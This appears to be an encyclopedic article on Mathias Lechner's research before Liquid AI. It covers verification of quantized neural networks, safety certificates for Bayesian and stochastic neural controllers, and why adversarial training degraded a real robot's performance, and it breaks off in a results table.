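# Mathias Lechner's research on neural network verification and robustness before Liquid AI

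## Lechner's doctoral work and how a neural network is verified

Mathias Lechner is a computer scientist who works on neural networks, robotics and formal verification. Formal verification means proving, by mathematics or exhaustive solving, that a system meets a stated requirement for every allowed input. Lechner earned his bachelor's and master's degrees at the Vienna University of Technology (TU Wien) and in September 2018 joined the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) as a doctoral student of Thomas Henzinger. He submitted his thesis, *Learning Verifiable Representations*, in May 2022 and then moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2023 ISTA gave him and his colleague Đorđe Žikelić its Outstanding Scientific Achievement Award for their work on proving safety in stochastic machine learning systems. He co-founded Liquid AI the same year and is its chief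 technology officer.

The thesis covers networks that run in low-precision arithmetic, adversarial training for robots, and controllers built from Bayesian neural networks. It draws on papers with several co-authors. The two papers on low precision list their authors alphabetically, so the order of names doesn't show who did what.

Proofs are useful partly because nobody can check a neural network by reading it as an auditor reads ordinary code, since millions of learned numbers determine what it computes. Small changes to an input can also change the network's answer. Lechner's thesis gives the example of a mobile robot that obeys hand gestures. Its image classifier recognised "stop" with 98.7% confidence, but after a barely visible change to the picture it chose "speed up" with 99.9%. Researchers call such a change an adversarial attack, and they call a network robust at an input if no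 attack up to a given size succeeds there.

### Specifications, tests and proofs

A specification has two halves: a condition φ on the input and a condition ψ on the output. For a network f, the claim to prove is that for every x

φ(x) and f(x) = y together imply ψ(y).

For robustness, φ might be "x differs from this picture of a nine by at most ε in every pixel", and ψ might be "the network still classifies x as a nine".

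Testing tries only some of the inputs that φ allows, because there can be too many to try them all. Pictures in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 255. If each pixel may change by at most one step, one picture has up to 3^784 neighbours, a number with 375 digits. Attack programs search this space more efficiently than random tests by following the network's gradient towards a wrong answer, but an attack may still exist when they fail to find one.

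A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if it also settles every case, with either a proof or a counterexample. Complete methods usually rely on a constraint solver. The solver takes φ, the equation of every neuron and the negation of ψ, and looks for values that satisfy them all. Any such values are a counterexample, and if none exist, the property is proved. The common tools are SMT solvers, which determine whether logical formulas over objects such as real numbers or bit strings can be satisfied, and mixed-integer linear programming, which handles linear inequalities over real numbers and integers.

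These tools suit networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and turn negative ones into zero. Once the solver fixes which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function, which linear programming can check quickly. But n units have up to 2^n on-off patterns, and in the worst case the solver must check a great many of them.

Interval bound propagation avoids that search by passing ranges of values rather than single numbers through the network. For example, a network might take an input x between 0 and 2, have two neurons, a = ReLU(2x − 1) and b = ReLU(x), and output y = a − b, with the requirement that y ≤ 2.

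- The value 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 3, so a lies between 0 and 3.
- b lies between 0 and 2.
- y therefore lies between 0 − 2 = −2 and 3 − 0 = 3.

The bound of 3 is too high to prove the requirement, even though y never actually exceeds 1. The method doesn't account for a and b depending on the same x, so it combines the largest a with the smallest b, which never occur together. A method whose bounds are always valid but sometimes too loose to prove a true requirement is called sound but incomplete. Splitting the input range in half tightens the bounds enough here. For x between 0 and 1 the bounds on y are −1 and 1, and for x between 1 and 2 they are −1 and 2, so the two halves together prove y ≤ 2. Verifiers that alternate between bounding and splitting are called branch-and-bound verifiers.

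All of this concerns a network on its own, with one input and one output. A controller, a network that maps the state of a machine to its next action, is harder to verify because each action changes the state the network receives next. A proof about this closed loop has to cover whole sequences of states, which are often infinite. Interval bounds can be chained through time for only a limited number of steps, because the widening compounds. If each step widens the bounds by 10%, they are almost 14,000 times as wide after 100 steps. Proofs over unlimited time instead use a certificate, a function or set of states whose checkable properties imply that the loop stays safe or reaches its goal.

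### When rounding changes the verdict

Phones, cars and other devices with limited power often run quantized networks, which use less energy because their numbers have only a few bits. According to rough figures in Lechner's thesis, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers on an older chip takes about 4 picojoules, while multiplying two 8-bit integers takes about 0.2.

Rounding can change a network's decision. Suppose a network computes 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, doubles it to 0.98 and raises an alarm above 0.9. On hardware that keeps one decimal place and drops the rest, 0.49 becomes 0.4, the doubled value is 0.8, and the network raises no alarm.

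The error does not always shrink steadily in finer versions of a network, so a proof for a coarse version may not cover the finer ones. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) showed this in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* with a small network that chooses between two classes, here A and B. The score of B is the input. The score of A is a constant that the network computes in steps, and after each step it drops the digits that do not fit. The original input, 1.5, belongs to class A, and an attacker may move it by up to 1, so B can score at most 2.5.

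| Precision | 0.5 × 1.5 | 1 minus that | × 1.5 | × 8 = score of A | Robust against B's 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 0.5 | 0.75, cut to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75, cut to 0.5 | 4 | Yes |
| Multiples of 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375, cut to 0.25 | 2 | No |
| Multiples of 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 3 | Yes |

The network is robust in exact arithmetic and at the finest and coarsest precisions, but open to attack in between. For an input of 4.5 that belongs to class B, with an attack size of 2, every verdict in the last column flips.

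Rounding a trained network can also invalidate its verification result. Giacobbe and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons, rounded it to between 6 and 10 bits, and translated each version into a formula about strings of bits that exactly reproduces the behavior of integer hardware. They then compared the answers with those of Reluplex, a verifier that assumes real numbers, on the 244 images for which every method finished. At 6 bits, 25% of the images were safe according to Reluplex but could be attacked on the rounded network. That share fell to 6.6% at 7 bits and 0.4% at 10. The opposite error, a false alarm, occurred for 3.3% of the images at 6 bits. At 7 bits, a gradient-based attack program missed about a tenth of the vulnerable images.

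Rounding also affected fairness. The group trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores and computed the largest possible difference between the predictions for two students who were identical except for gender. The difference rose from 15 points at 10 bits to 22 points at 6 bits. The average prediction error hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the increase.

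The solver was slow, taking a median of 18 minutes per image at 6 bits and almost nine hours at 10. The group achieved even these times only by arranging each neuron's long sum as a balanced tree instead of a chain. With the chain, the solver hit its 16-hour limit on everything above 6 bits.

### How hard the problem is

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) argued in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2021, that the difficulty of verifying quantized networks comes from the problem itself rather than from a slow method. Verifying idealized ReLU networks against linear inequalities is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. The group proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as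 hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE, the class of those problems, contains all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more.

The proof translates quantified Boolean formulas into questions about networks. An example of such a formula is "for every x there is a y that differs from x", where both are 0 or 1. Since y may depend on x, a solution is a whole table of values for y, with one entry for each combination of the "for every" variables. With k such variables there are 2^k combinations. The construction lays them all side by side in binary words of 2^k bits:

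- For each "for every" variable, a part of the network outputs a fixed word that lists the variable's value in each combination.
- For each "there is" variable, the input to the network supplies the table, and the network copies it across the combinations on which the variable does not depend.
- The specification applies the formula to these words bit by bit and compares the result with a word of all ones.

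A suitable input exists exactly when the formula is true. The example has one "for every" variable, so the words have two bits and x becomes 01. The input 10 differs from it in both places, so the formula holds. If the order is swapped to "there is a y that differs from every x", y cannot depend on x, so its word must be 00 or 11. Neither differs from 01 in both places, so the formula is false.

Henzinger and colleagues caution that their specification language allows logical operations on entire words, which goes beyond the linear inequalities mostly used in practice. The introduction to Lechner's thesis omits this condition and states the result for robustness itself, which is more than the theorem supports.

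*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) showed that this caveat matters a great deal. With linear specifications, verifying quantized networks is NP-complete, just as it is for real-valued ones. With the richer language, it is still NP-complete if the network is already quantized. The complexity rises to PSPACE only when the specification uses the richer language and the word length is a separate part of the problem, written in binary. Writing the length in binary lets the construction use very long words. Twenty "for every" variables require words of more than a million bits, but the number 1,048,576 takes only 21 binary digits. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra hardness to the specification language rather than to quantization, though by their own results the language alone does not produce it.

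An 8-bit image classifier with a robustness requirement meets neither condition, so the theorem poorly explains why solvers struggled with such networks. Henzinger and colleagues also give a better explanation. Over real numbers, a ReLU has two straight pieces. Rounding turns it into a step function whose number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits, and linear programming loses the structure that made it fast.

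### Three simplifications for the solver

The practical half of the 2021 paper keeps the exact bit-level formula and makes it smaller. A quick interval analysis runs first and yields a range for every neuron, and Henzinger and colleagues then simplify in three ways:

- **Dead branches.** A quantized neuron cuts off its value at zero and at a maximum. If its range already lies between the two, neither cut can happen, and the solver no longer has to consider them as separate cases.
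- **Fewer bits.** A sum over 784 inputs in a 6-bit network needs 23 bits if the formula has to allow for the worst conceivable total. If the analysis shows that the sum stays between −100 and 100, then 8 bits are enough.
- **Shared multiplications.** Rounded weights often coincide or differ by a factor of two. Once the formula contains 3x, it can obtain 6x by shifting the bits one place.

The test network had 52,650 parameters at 6 bits. The baseline was the 2020 encoding, run with both its original solver backend and a newer one.

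| Robustness checks | Best baseline | With the simplifications |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 1, solved | 92 (92.9%) | 99 (100%) |
| MNIST, ε = 4, solved | 1 (1.0%) | 54 (55.7%) |
| MNIST, median time | 2,798 s | 5 s |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), ε = 4, solved | 0 | 18 (40.9%) |
| Fashion-MNIST, median time | 3,105 s | 4 s |

The times exclude every check that hit the time limit. This probably makes the baseline look faster than it is, because its median covers mostly the easy checks at small ε. The medians differ by a factor of about 560 in the comparison with the stronger backend, and the paper's "three orders of magnitude" fits the comparison with the older backend.

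Most of the gain came from the dead-branch step, which uses a quick interval analysis to find cases the slower exact solver can skip. The method solved 318 MNIST checks with all three ideas, but only 88 without this step. It still solved 315 without the bit saving and 316 without the shared multiplications. The authors suspect that the latter two steps tie variables together in ways that hinder the solver's fast first search.

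### Training a network so that it can be verified

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) relied much more heavily on intervals in the next paper, *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, published at AAAI in 2023. They dropped the constraint solver and trained networks so that interval bounds would suffice to prove them robust.

During training, each picture enters the network as a range, x − ε to x + ε, and every layer passes on a lower and an upper bound. Rounding down keeps the bounds valid because it never reverses the order of two numbers. But the rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient there is zero and can't guide training. The standard workaround, which the method uses, is to round when computing the output but treat rounding as having slope 1 when computing the gradient. The loss penalises every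 case in which the lower bound of the correct class falls below the upper bound of another. Over the course of training, ε grows from 0 to 4.

The accompanying verifier is a branch-and-bound procedure. It computes interval bounds for a box of inputs and discards the box if the bounds prove robustness. Otherwise it searches the box for an attack and, if it finds none, splits the box in two along its widest side. Interval methods like this are generally not complete for real-valued networks, but a quantized network has only finitely many possible inputs, so the splitting eventually stops and the procedure always ends with a correct answer. The verifier also runs entirely on graphics processors, which the earlier solver-based methods could not use.

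On MNIST, the 8-bit network classified 99.2% of the test images correctly and was proved robust at ε = 4 on 95.6%, compared with 53% for the 2021 method. On Fashion-MNIST, the proved share rose from 36% to 59.8%. These results come from different networks, however. The new MNIST classifier is much larger (its filter sizes imply over three million parameters) and was trained specifically for this test. Nearly all of the progress came from training a network that is easy to verify. Lechner and colleagues found that cutting boxes reduced the undecided MNIST images only from 3.51% to 3.47%.

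That approach failed on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. One training setting gave 83.1% accuracy but no provable robustness. Another gave provable robustness at ε = 4 for 22.4% of the images, but the network classified only 30% of unaltered images correctly. The authors traced the failure to the limited number range. Under interval propagation, the bounds of inner neurons reach the smallest and largest representable values, where the gradient is zero, so learning stops. Larger networks did not help on any of the three datasets.

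### The scale of verification now

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list thirteen tools and 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The networks range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, the size of the image classifier VGGNet16. The benchmarks' proposers chose the networks, and a network's inclusion does not mean that the tools can reliably verify it. VGGNet16 accounts for 18 problems, with an average time limit of 20 minutes each, and a tool that runs out of time on a problem scores nothing for it. The networks in control benchmarks are far smaller. Those in benchmarks on certificates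 for neural controllers have between 275 and about 4,000 parameters.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. Its linear bounds are much tighter than plain intervals. Second place went to vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

None of this means that verifying an 8-bit network with 138 million parameters is feasible. Many of the algorithms treat a network as a function on real numbers, an assumption that Giacobbe and colleagues criticised in 2020 and that has caused problems in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a small numerical tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required counterexamples to satisfy the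 input conditions exactly and fixed one reference program for computing the outputs. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases may still give different results on another implementation.

Work on exact arithmetic has continued alongside the competition. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) extends the problem to floating-point programs, and *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) extends it to attackers who corrupt a quantized network's stored bits. Both cite the 2021 paper by Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić. The largest network with robustness proofs in Lechner's own papers on quantized networks is the 2023 paper's classifier, which has about three million parameters. Those proofs concern small greyscale images of digits.

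## Proofs that a neural controller stays safe or reaches its goal

Control engineers have methods for proving that a closed loop is safe when the controller and its environment are both deterministic. In *Closed-loop Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks and Stochastic Control Systems*, Lechner (2022) called that case "solved" (his quotation marks) and presented work on two harder cases, a random controller in a deterministic environment and a deterministic controller in a random environment. He left the case where both are random to future work. The papers on the two harder cases list him and Žikelić as equal contributors, with Krishnendu Chatterjee and Henzinger as co-authors.

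### Why a Bayesian controller is unsafe by default

In a Bayesian neural network, each weight is a probability distribution, usually a Gaussian, and each use of the network samples a different ordinary network. The spread of the sampled networks' outputs indicates how uncertain a prediction is, which appeals to designers of robots and medical systems. But a Gaussian is unbounded, so extreme weights are always possible, though very unlikely, and there is usually some chance of sampling a network that steers the machine into danger.

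The controller draws new weights at every step, so even a tiny risk per draw adds up. Suppose one draw in a million causes a crash and the controller acts 20 times a second. It makes a million draws in about 14 hours, with a 63% chance of a crash in that time.

In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) proposed cutting off the tails of the weight distributions. They look for a number ε such that the system is safe as long as every weight stays within ε of its mean. The controller then rejects any sampled weights outside that range. Earlier methods used sampling to estimate the probability of safety over a limited time. This method is meant to give certainty over unlimited time, because the group argues that a 99.9% guarantee is too weak for a car that millions of people drive.

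The range contains infinitely many networks, so a solver cannot check them one at a time. If it treated the weights as unknowns, it would have to multiply them by the unknown neuron outputs, which linear programming doesn't allow. The group avoids this by using the fact that a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Suppose a neuron outputs 3, and the weight on its connection has mean 2 with ε = 0.5. Its contribution to the next neuron lies between 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 and 2.5 × 3 = 7.5. These limits are linear in the neuron's output, so the solver needs no variable for the weight. Inputs to the first layer can be negative, which swaps the limits, so that layer needs extra variables. The encoding has a solution exactly when some network in the range breaks the specification.

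### The invariant set and the learner-verifier loop

That deals with one step. For unlimited time the group uses a certificate known as an invariant set, a set of states with three properties:

- It contains every state in which the machine may start.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- From any state in the set, every network in the allowed range leads to another state in the set.

The machine starts inside a set of safe states and no step takes it out, so it never reaches an unsafe state. This means there is no need to track its path through time, which avoids the problem of bounds that widen with each step.

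The hard part is finding such a set, and here the group uses a second, ordinary neural network, g. The candidate set consists of all states x with g(x) ≥ 0. One of the test systems is the inverted pendulum, a rod that the controller has to balance upright by applying torque. Its state consists of an angle and an angular velocity. The rod starts within 30 degrees of upright and moving slowly, and it counts as fallen beyond about 52 degrees or at high speed. The learner-verifier loop then runs as follows:

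1. The learner samples starting states and unsafe states and trains g, which has 12 hidden neurons, to put the former inside the set and the latter outside. An optional step, bootstrapping, adds random states from elsewhere and labels them by simulating whether the rod falls.
2. The verifier asks a mixed-integer solver for a state in the set and weights in the allowed range that together lead out of the set. It also searches for starting states outside the set and unsafe states inside it.
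3. If the solver finds a counterexample, the learner adds it to the training data and retrains g. For a step from x inside to x′ outside, the learner can either expel x or admit x′. The penalty is a product of two terms, so fixing one of them is enough.
4. If the solver establishes that no counterexample exists, the set is invariant and the proof is complete.

The group starts with a small ε and raises it after each success, reusing the previous network. On the pendulum, the first candidate failed and the retrained one passed. Simulation and sampling only help find the candidate. The proof depends entirely on the solver's checks, so a poor training run cannot produce a false guarantee.

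The table gives the largest ε for which the group proved safety with bootstrapping, and the running time. ε is measured in standard deviations (σ) of the weights. The controllers had 16 hidden neurons. In one version the first layer had fixed weights, and in the other all layers were Bayesian.

| Benchmark | State variables | First layer fixed | All layers Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | 2 | 2σ (760 s) | 0.5σ (96 s) |
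| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 2σ (40 s) | 1.5σ (877 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 3 | 2σ (154 s) | 1.5σ (225 s) |

Retraining on counterexamples mattered most. Without it, only one of the six searches succeeded, and only at 0.2σ. Without bootstrapping, both collision-avoidance searches failed. That benchmark is a weak test of safety over unlimited time because the encounter is soon over. The intruder starts five steps away and comes one step closer each time.

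The published algorithm returns "Unsafe" when time runs out, even though it has only failed to prove the controller safe. The true safe ranges may therefore be larger than those in the table. The group left methods for showing that a range is unsafe to future work.

### How much randomness survives

The 2021 paper does not give the share of the weight distribution that these ranges cover. A Gaussian weight lies within 2 standard deviations of its mean 95.45% of the time, so 100 independent weights all do so about 1% of the time (0.9545^100).

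In *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers* (AAAI 2023), Zeng, Yang and colleagues calculated how much of the probability the safe ranges cover for the actual controllers. With the first layer fixed, they cover 45%, 45% and 9%. With all layers Bayesian, they cover about one part in a million for the pendulum, 7 parts in 100 billion for collision avoidance and 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹ for the linear system. The last three figures correspond to more weights than the layer sizes in the 2021 paper imply, but the smaller counts would still give less than 0.01% in every case.

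These shares matter less because the controller can redraw a single weight that falls outside the safe range instead of the whole network. This works because the weights are independent and the range limits each one separately. But the limits also reduce the spread of the weights, which is meant to express uncertainty. Cutting a Gaussian off at 1.5 standard deviations leaves 74% of its original standard deviation, and cutting it off at 0.5 leaves 28%.

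Zeng and colleagues covered most of the weight distribution by using many small boxes instead of a single box around the mean. They computed a band of safe actions around a polynomial that approximates the controller, then sampled weights and collected small boxes of weights for which the controller's actions stay within the band. On the same three benchmarks, these boxes covered between 82% and 99% of the probability. On six nonlinear systems with up to seven state variables, they covered at least 95%, though the controllers still had only 16 hidden neurons.

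### Keeping later updates safe

The proven range can also keep a controller safe while it is still learning. Reinforcement learning improves a controller by trial and error, which requires random actions that can do damage on a real machine. Lechner and colleagues sketch a cycle that avoids this. They compute a safe ε for the current controller and let it explore using only weights within that range. Then they update the means, limiting the change in each to ε.

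For example, if a mean is 0.80 and ε is 0.05, an update to 0.90 is limited to 0.85. The existing proof covers the updated network because it covers every network in the range. It doesn't cover random exploration around the new mean, which would reach weights up to 0.90, so each round needs a new proof. Finding ε for the pendulum took between 40 seconds and 15 minutes, so thousands of updates would be slow. The paper's experiments don't include this cycle of updates and new proofs.

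### When the environment is random

A random disturbance, such as a gust of wind, can push a machine out of almost any set of states, so invariant sets are often unavailable. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021), Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues addressed this case by adapting a tool that programming-language researchers use to prove that programs with random steps eventually stop.

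A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. A ranking supermartingale is stricter. It is a function V that assigns each state a number, never negative, such that at every state x outside the target region

E[V(next state)] ≤ V(x) − ε.

Here ε is a fixed positive drop and has nothing to do with the range of weights above. On an unlucky step V may rise. On average it falls by at least ε, and since it can't fall below zero, the machine reaches the target region with probability 1. The same reasoning limits the time T that this takes from a starting state x₀:

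E[T] ≤ V(x₀)/ε.

If V(x₀) = 10 and ε = 0.1, the machine needs at most 100 steps on average to reach the target region. The chance that it needs t steps or more is at most V(x₀)/(εt), so the chance that it needs 1,000 or more is at most 10%. The paper assumes that the machine cannot leave the target region once it is inside.

V is again a neural network, and a similar loop trains and checks it. No formula exists for the expected value of V after the next step, so the verifier computes an upper bound. It divides the possible disturbances into cells, bounds V on each cell by interval propagation, and averages the bounds, weighted by the cells' probabilities. If two cells are equally likely and V is at most 4 on one and 6 on the other, the expected value is at most 5.

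The condition has to hold at infinitely many states, but the verifier checks only a grid. This works because the functions involved are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that their outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their inputs. Suppose that every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, and that the multiples for V, the controller and the machine's dynamics are L_V, L_π and L_f. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes V by at most L_V·τ. It changes the value of V one step later by at most L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ. The verifier therefore demands that V drop at each grid point by more than the sum of the two,

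τ · L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1).

With L_V = 2, L_f = 1, L_π = 3 and τ = 0.01, this margin is 0.1. If V drops by more than 0.1 at every grid point, it also drops at every state in between. Smaller L values permit a coarser grid, so training penalises networks whose outputs change too steeply.

Lechner and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and seven need 100 trillion. The researchers tested the method on two systems, each with two state variables. The proofs took 559 seconds for a linear system and 176 seconds for a pendulum with random disturbances. The controllers were much larger than the Bayesian ones because no constraint solver had to search through them. The one for the pendulum had about 17,000 parameters.

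### Reaching a goal while avoiding danger

A ranking supermartingale guarantees arrival but allows the machine to pass through dangerous states on the way. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022; published at AAAI 2023) added two conditions so that the machine reaches the target without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p. V must be at most 1 at every starting state and at least 1/(1 − p), or 20 when p = 0.95, at every unsafe state. V must still decrease in expectation outside the target, but only at states where it is at most 1/(1 − p).

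The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with 1 euro and plays games that never favour the player. The chance of ever holding 20 euros is at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would make the expected holding more than 1 euro. Likewise, V has at most a 5% chance of climbing from 1 to 20. If it doesn't, its steady expected decrease takes the machine to the target. For p = 1, the required height would be infinite, so the method cannot prove that safety is certain when unsafe states exist.

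The learner trains the controller and V together. The highest probabilities the group proved were 93.3% for a two-dimensional system, 92.1% for the pendulum and 90.4% for a task with two obstacles. For comparison, they trained the older certificate only for arrival and then derived a safety bound from it. This gave 83.4% for the two-dimensional system, 47.9% for the pendulum and no proof for the obstacle task.

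The group also tried starting from poorly trained controllers, and the loop found no proof on any task when the controller stayed fixed. When the loop could also change the controller, it proved 96.7% on the two-dimensional system and 80.9% on the obstacle task, but it still failed on the pendulum. The 96.7% is higher than the 93.3% from the better-trained start, so these numbers partly reflect how well a particular search went. They are lower bounds, so the true probabilities may be higher. Still, a proven 92.1% permits a failure in about one run out of 13, and a year earlier the same researchers had called 99.9% too weak for cars.

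The bounds get weaker as tasks get longer. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) split a task into subtasks, trained a controller and a certificate for each, and multiplied the probabilities. They also tightened the bound by using the minimum number of steps from a starting state to an unsafe one. With the paper's example values, this raises the bound from the same certificate from 99% to 99.87%.

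Their test was a square of nine rooms, which an agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one without touching a wall. The direct method proved nothing. The split version found a route in three legs and proved success rates of at least 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5% for the legs, and at least 33.0% for the whole route. The agent never hit a wall in the simulated runs that the paper plots, so the 33.0% bound is probably far below the real success rate.

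### Known models and small systems

All four papers by Lechner, Žikelić and their co-authors require a known mathematical model of the machine and the exact probability distribution of any disturbances. The controller receives the true state rather than a camera image. The systems have two or three state variables. The papers also treat networks as functions on real numbers, an assumption that Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner had criticised in 2020.

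The proof for the Bayesian pendulum applies only to a simplified model, which is easier to balance than a real pendulum. Mixed-integer solvers need straight lines, so the group replaced the sine in the gravity term with line segments. At 30 degrees from upright, gravity's torque on a real rod is half its maximum. By the formula in the paper's appendix, the torque on the simplified rod is only a third of the maximum, so that rod falls more slowly.

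Other researchers have tried to avoid relying on a known model of the machine. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) uses a Bayesian neural network as a learned model of the machine's dynamics, not as the controller, and computes lower bounds on the probability of reaching a goal safely. It also reports much higher bounds for controllers built from the specification than for controllers trained in the ordinary way. The bounds hold for the learned model, so their usefulness for the real machine depends on how accurately the model describes it.

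*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) assumes no model of the system's dynamics. A monitor watches the running system for violations of the safety requirement or the certificate's conditions, and these violations become training data for repairing both the controller and the certificate networks. The method keeps the retraining step of the learner-verifier loop but replaces the proof with runtime monitoring. According to the paper, correctness cannot be guaranteed in this setting without further assumptions about the dynamics.

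Two papers from 2025 aim to reduce the computation needed to check certificates. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* applies linear bounds, the kind that the competition winner α,β-CROWN computes, to certificates that separate safe states from unsafe ones. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* checks the certificate while the machine is running, and only for the states that the machine could reach within a limited time. This avoids having to verify the whole state space in advance, but each check is valid only for that limited time. In a case study on satellite rendezvous, the method detected violations of the certificate and added little computing time.

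## Why adversarial training made robots perform worse

The proofs for controllers rely on the machine's true state, but many robots have only camera images or laser scans. Engineers usually defend networks that use such inputs against adversarial attacks with adversarial training rather than proofs. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tried this defence on a real robot, which then performed worse in ordinary use. In most recent studies of much larger models, the drop in ordinary performance was far smaller.

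### Training on the worst case

An attack can succeed with barely visible changes because it makes so many at once. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. If changing each number by one step raises the score of a wrong class by 0.0001, changing all of them raises it by almost 20. The fast gradient sign method, a common attack, shifts every number by the maximum allowed amount, ε, in the direction that the network's gradient indicates is more harmful.

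Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to minimise the average loss L, a measure of how far its outputs are from the correct answers y. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss on the worst input near each example:

min over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ max L(yᵢ, f_θ(x̃)), with the maximum over all x̃ within ε of xᵢ.

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered inputs. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) reports clean accuracy above 96% for standard networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 89% for a leading adversarially trained network.

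The 2021 paper generalises the method to safety-domain training. The designer picks regions D₁ to D_k of possible inputs and gives each region a label z. Training then minimises

(1/n) · Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f_θ(xᵢ)) + λ · (1/k) · Σⱼ max L(zⱼ, f_θ(x)), with each maximum over all x in Dⱼ.

The number λ sets the weight of the safety term. If the regions are small neighbourhoods of the training examples, that term is the adversarial training objective. A region can also be large. For example, it can contain every laser scan with an object just ahead and have the label "don't drive forward". Searching for the highest loss in each region with gradients takes less compute than interval bound propagation, but interval bound propagation gives a guaranteed upper bound on that loss. Training continues until the worst loss in every region is at most a chosen threshold δ.

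### Where the errors fall

Accuracy counts errors, but for a robot their distribution matters too. TechTalks' *Adversarial training reduces safety of neural networks in robots* compares two networks that are both wrong 5% of the time. Scattered errors may do little harm, while the same number in a row can cause a crash. Lechner and colleagues define three patterns, using a loss threshold η:

- A transient error is a single input with a loss above η, surrounded by inputs with losses below η. For example, a gesture network misreads one camera frame of an idle operator and switches the robot on.
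- A systematic error is a loss above η on every input. A steering network that always pulls to the left would be an example.
- A conditional error is a region where the average loss is above η, while the average elsewhere is below it. For example, a robot drives well in open rooms but gets stuck in narrow hallways.

The paper's Theorem 1 is meant to show that safety-domain training tends to cause conditional errors. It states that the expected loss outside the safety regions is at least as high as the expected loss inside them. The proof has four steps:

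1. Training stopped only when the worst loss in every region was at most δ, so the expected loss inside the regions is at most δ.
2. By assumption, the expected loss on new data is at least the average loss on the training data.
3. The average loss on the training data is at least δ.
4. The expected loss outside is therefore at least δ, and the expected loss inside is at most δ.

Step 3 does not follow from the paper's assumption that the total loss, including the safety term, is at least δ. The proof requires the ordinary loss alone to be at least δ. Suppose δ = 0.10 and λ = 1, with an ordinary loss of 0.04 and an average worst-case loss of 0.08. The total is 0.12, so the assumption holds, but the ordinary loss is well below δ. The expected loss could then be 0.07 inside the regions and 0.05 outside, which contradicts the theorem. The stated assumption implies only that the ordinary loss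 is at least (1 − λ)δ, which is zero when λ = 1.

Assuming that the ordinary loss is at least δ repairs the proof. Step 2 concerns the whole data distribution, while the proof applies it only to the part outside the regions, but the step is still valid under this assumption. The overall expected loss is a weighted average of the expected losses inside and outside the regions, so if the overall loss is at least δ and the inside loss is at most δ, the outside loss must be at least δ.

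The repaired theorem is true but weak. It comes close to assuming its conclusion, that the network does better where training pushed harder. It also compares two parts of the input space for one network, whereas showing that safety training adds errors requires comparing networks trained with and without it. The paper attempts this by also arguing that the new errors lie near the edges of the safety regions, but the inequality in its formula is reversed and puts them at least a distance K from every region. Lechner told TechTalks that the theory was "limited" and suggested that adversarial training amounts to "re-weighting the importance of different parts of the data domain". The case against adversarial training therefore depends on the experiments.

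### One robot and seven scenarios

The robot had four wheels, a camera, and a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. An operator switched the robot on and off with gestures, and while it was on, it followed the operator from about a metre away. One network classified the gestures. Another turned each lidar scan of 541 distances into one of seven commands: stay, drive forward (straight, left or right), or drive backward (straight, left or right).

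Lechner and colleagues trained the lidar network at four safety levels. At levels 1 to 3, they used interval bounds to rule out any forward command for the scans in the second column.

| Level | Scans that rule out driving forward | Validation accuracy | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
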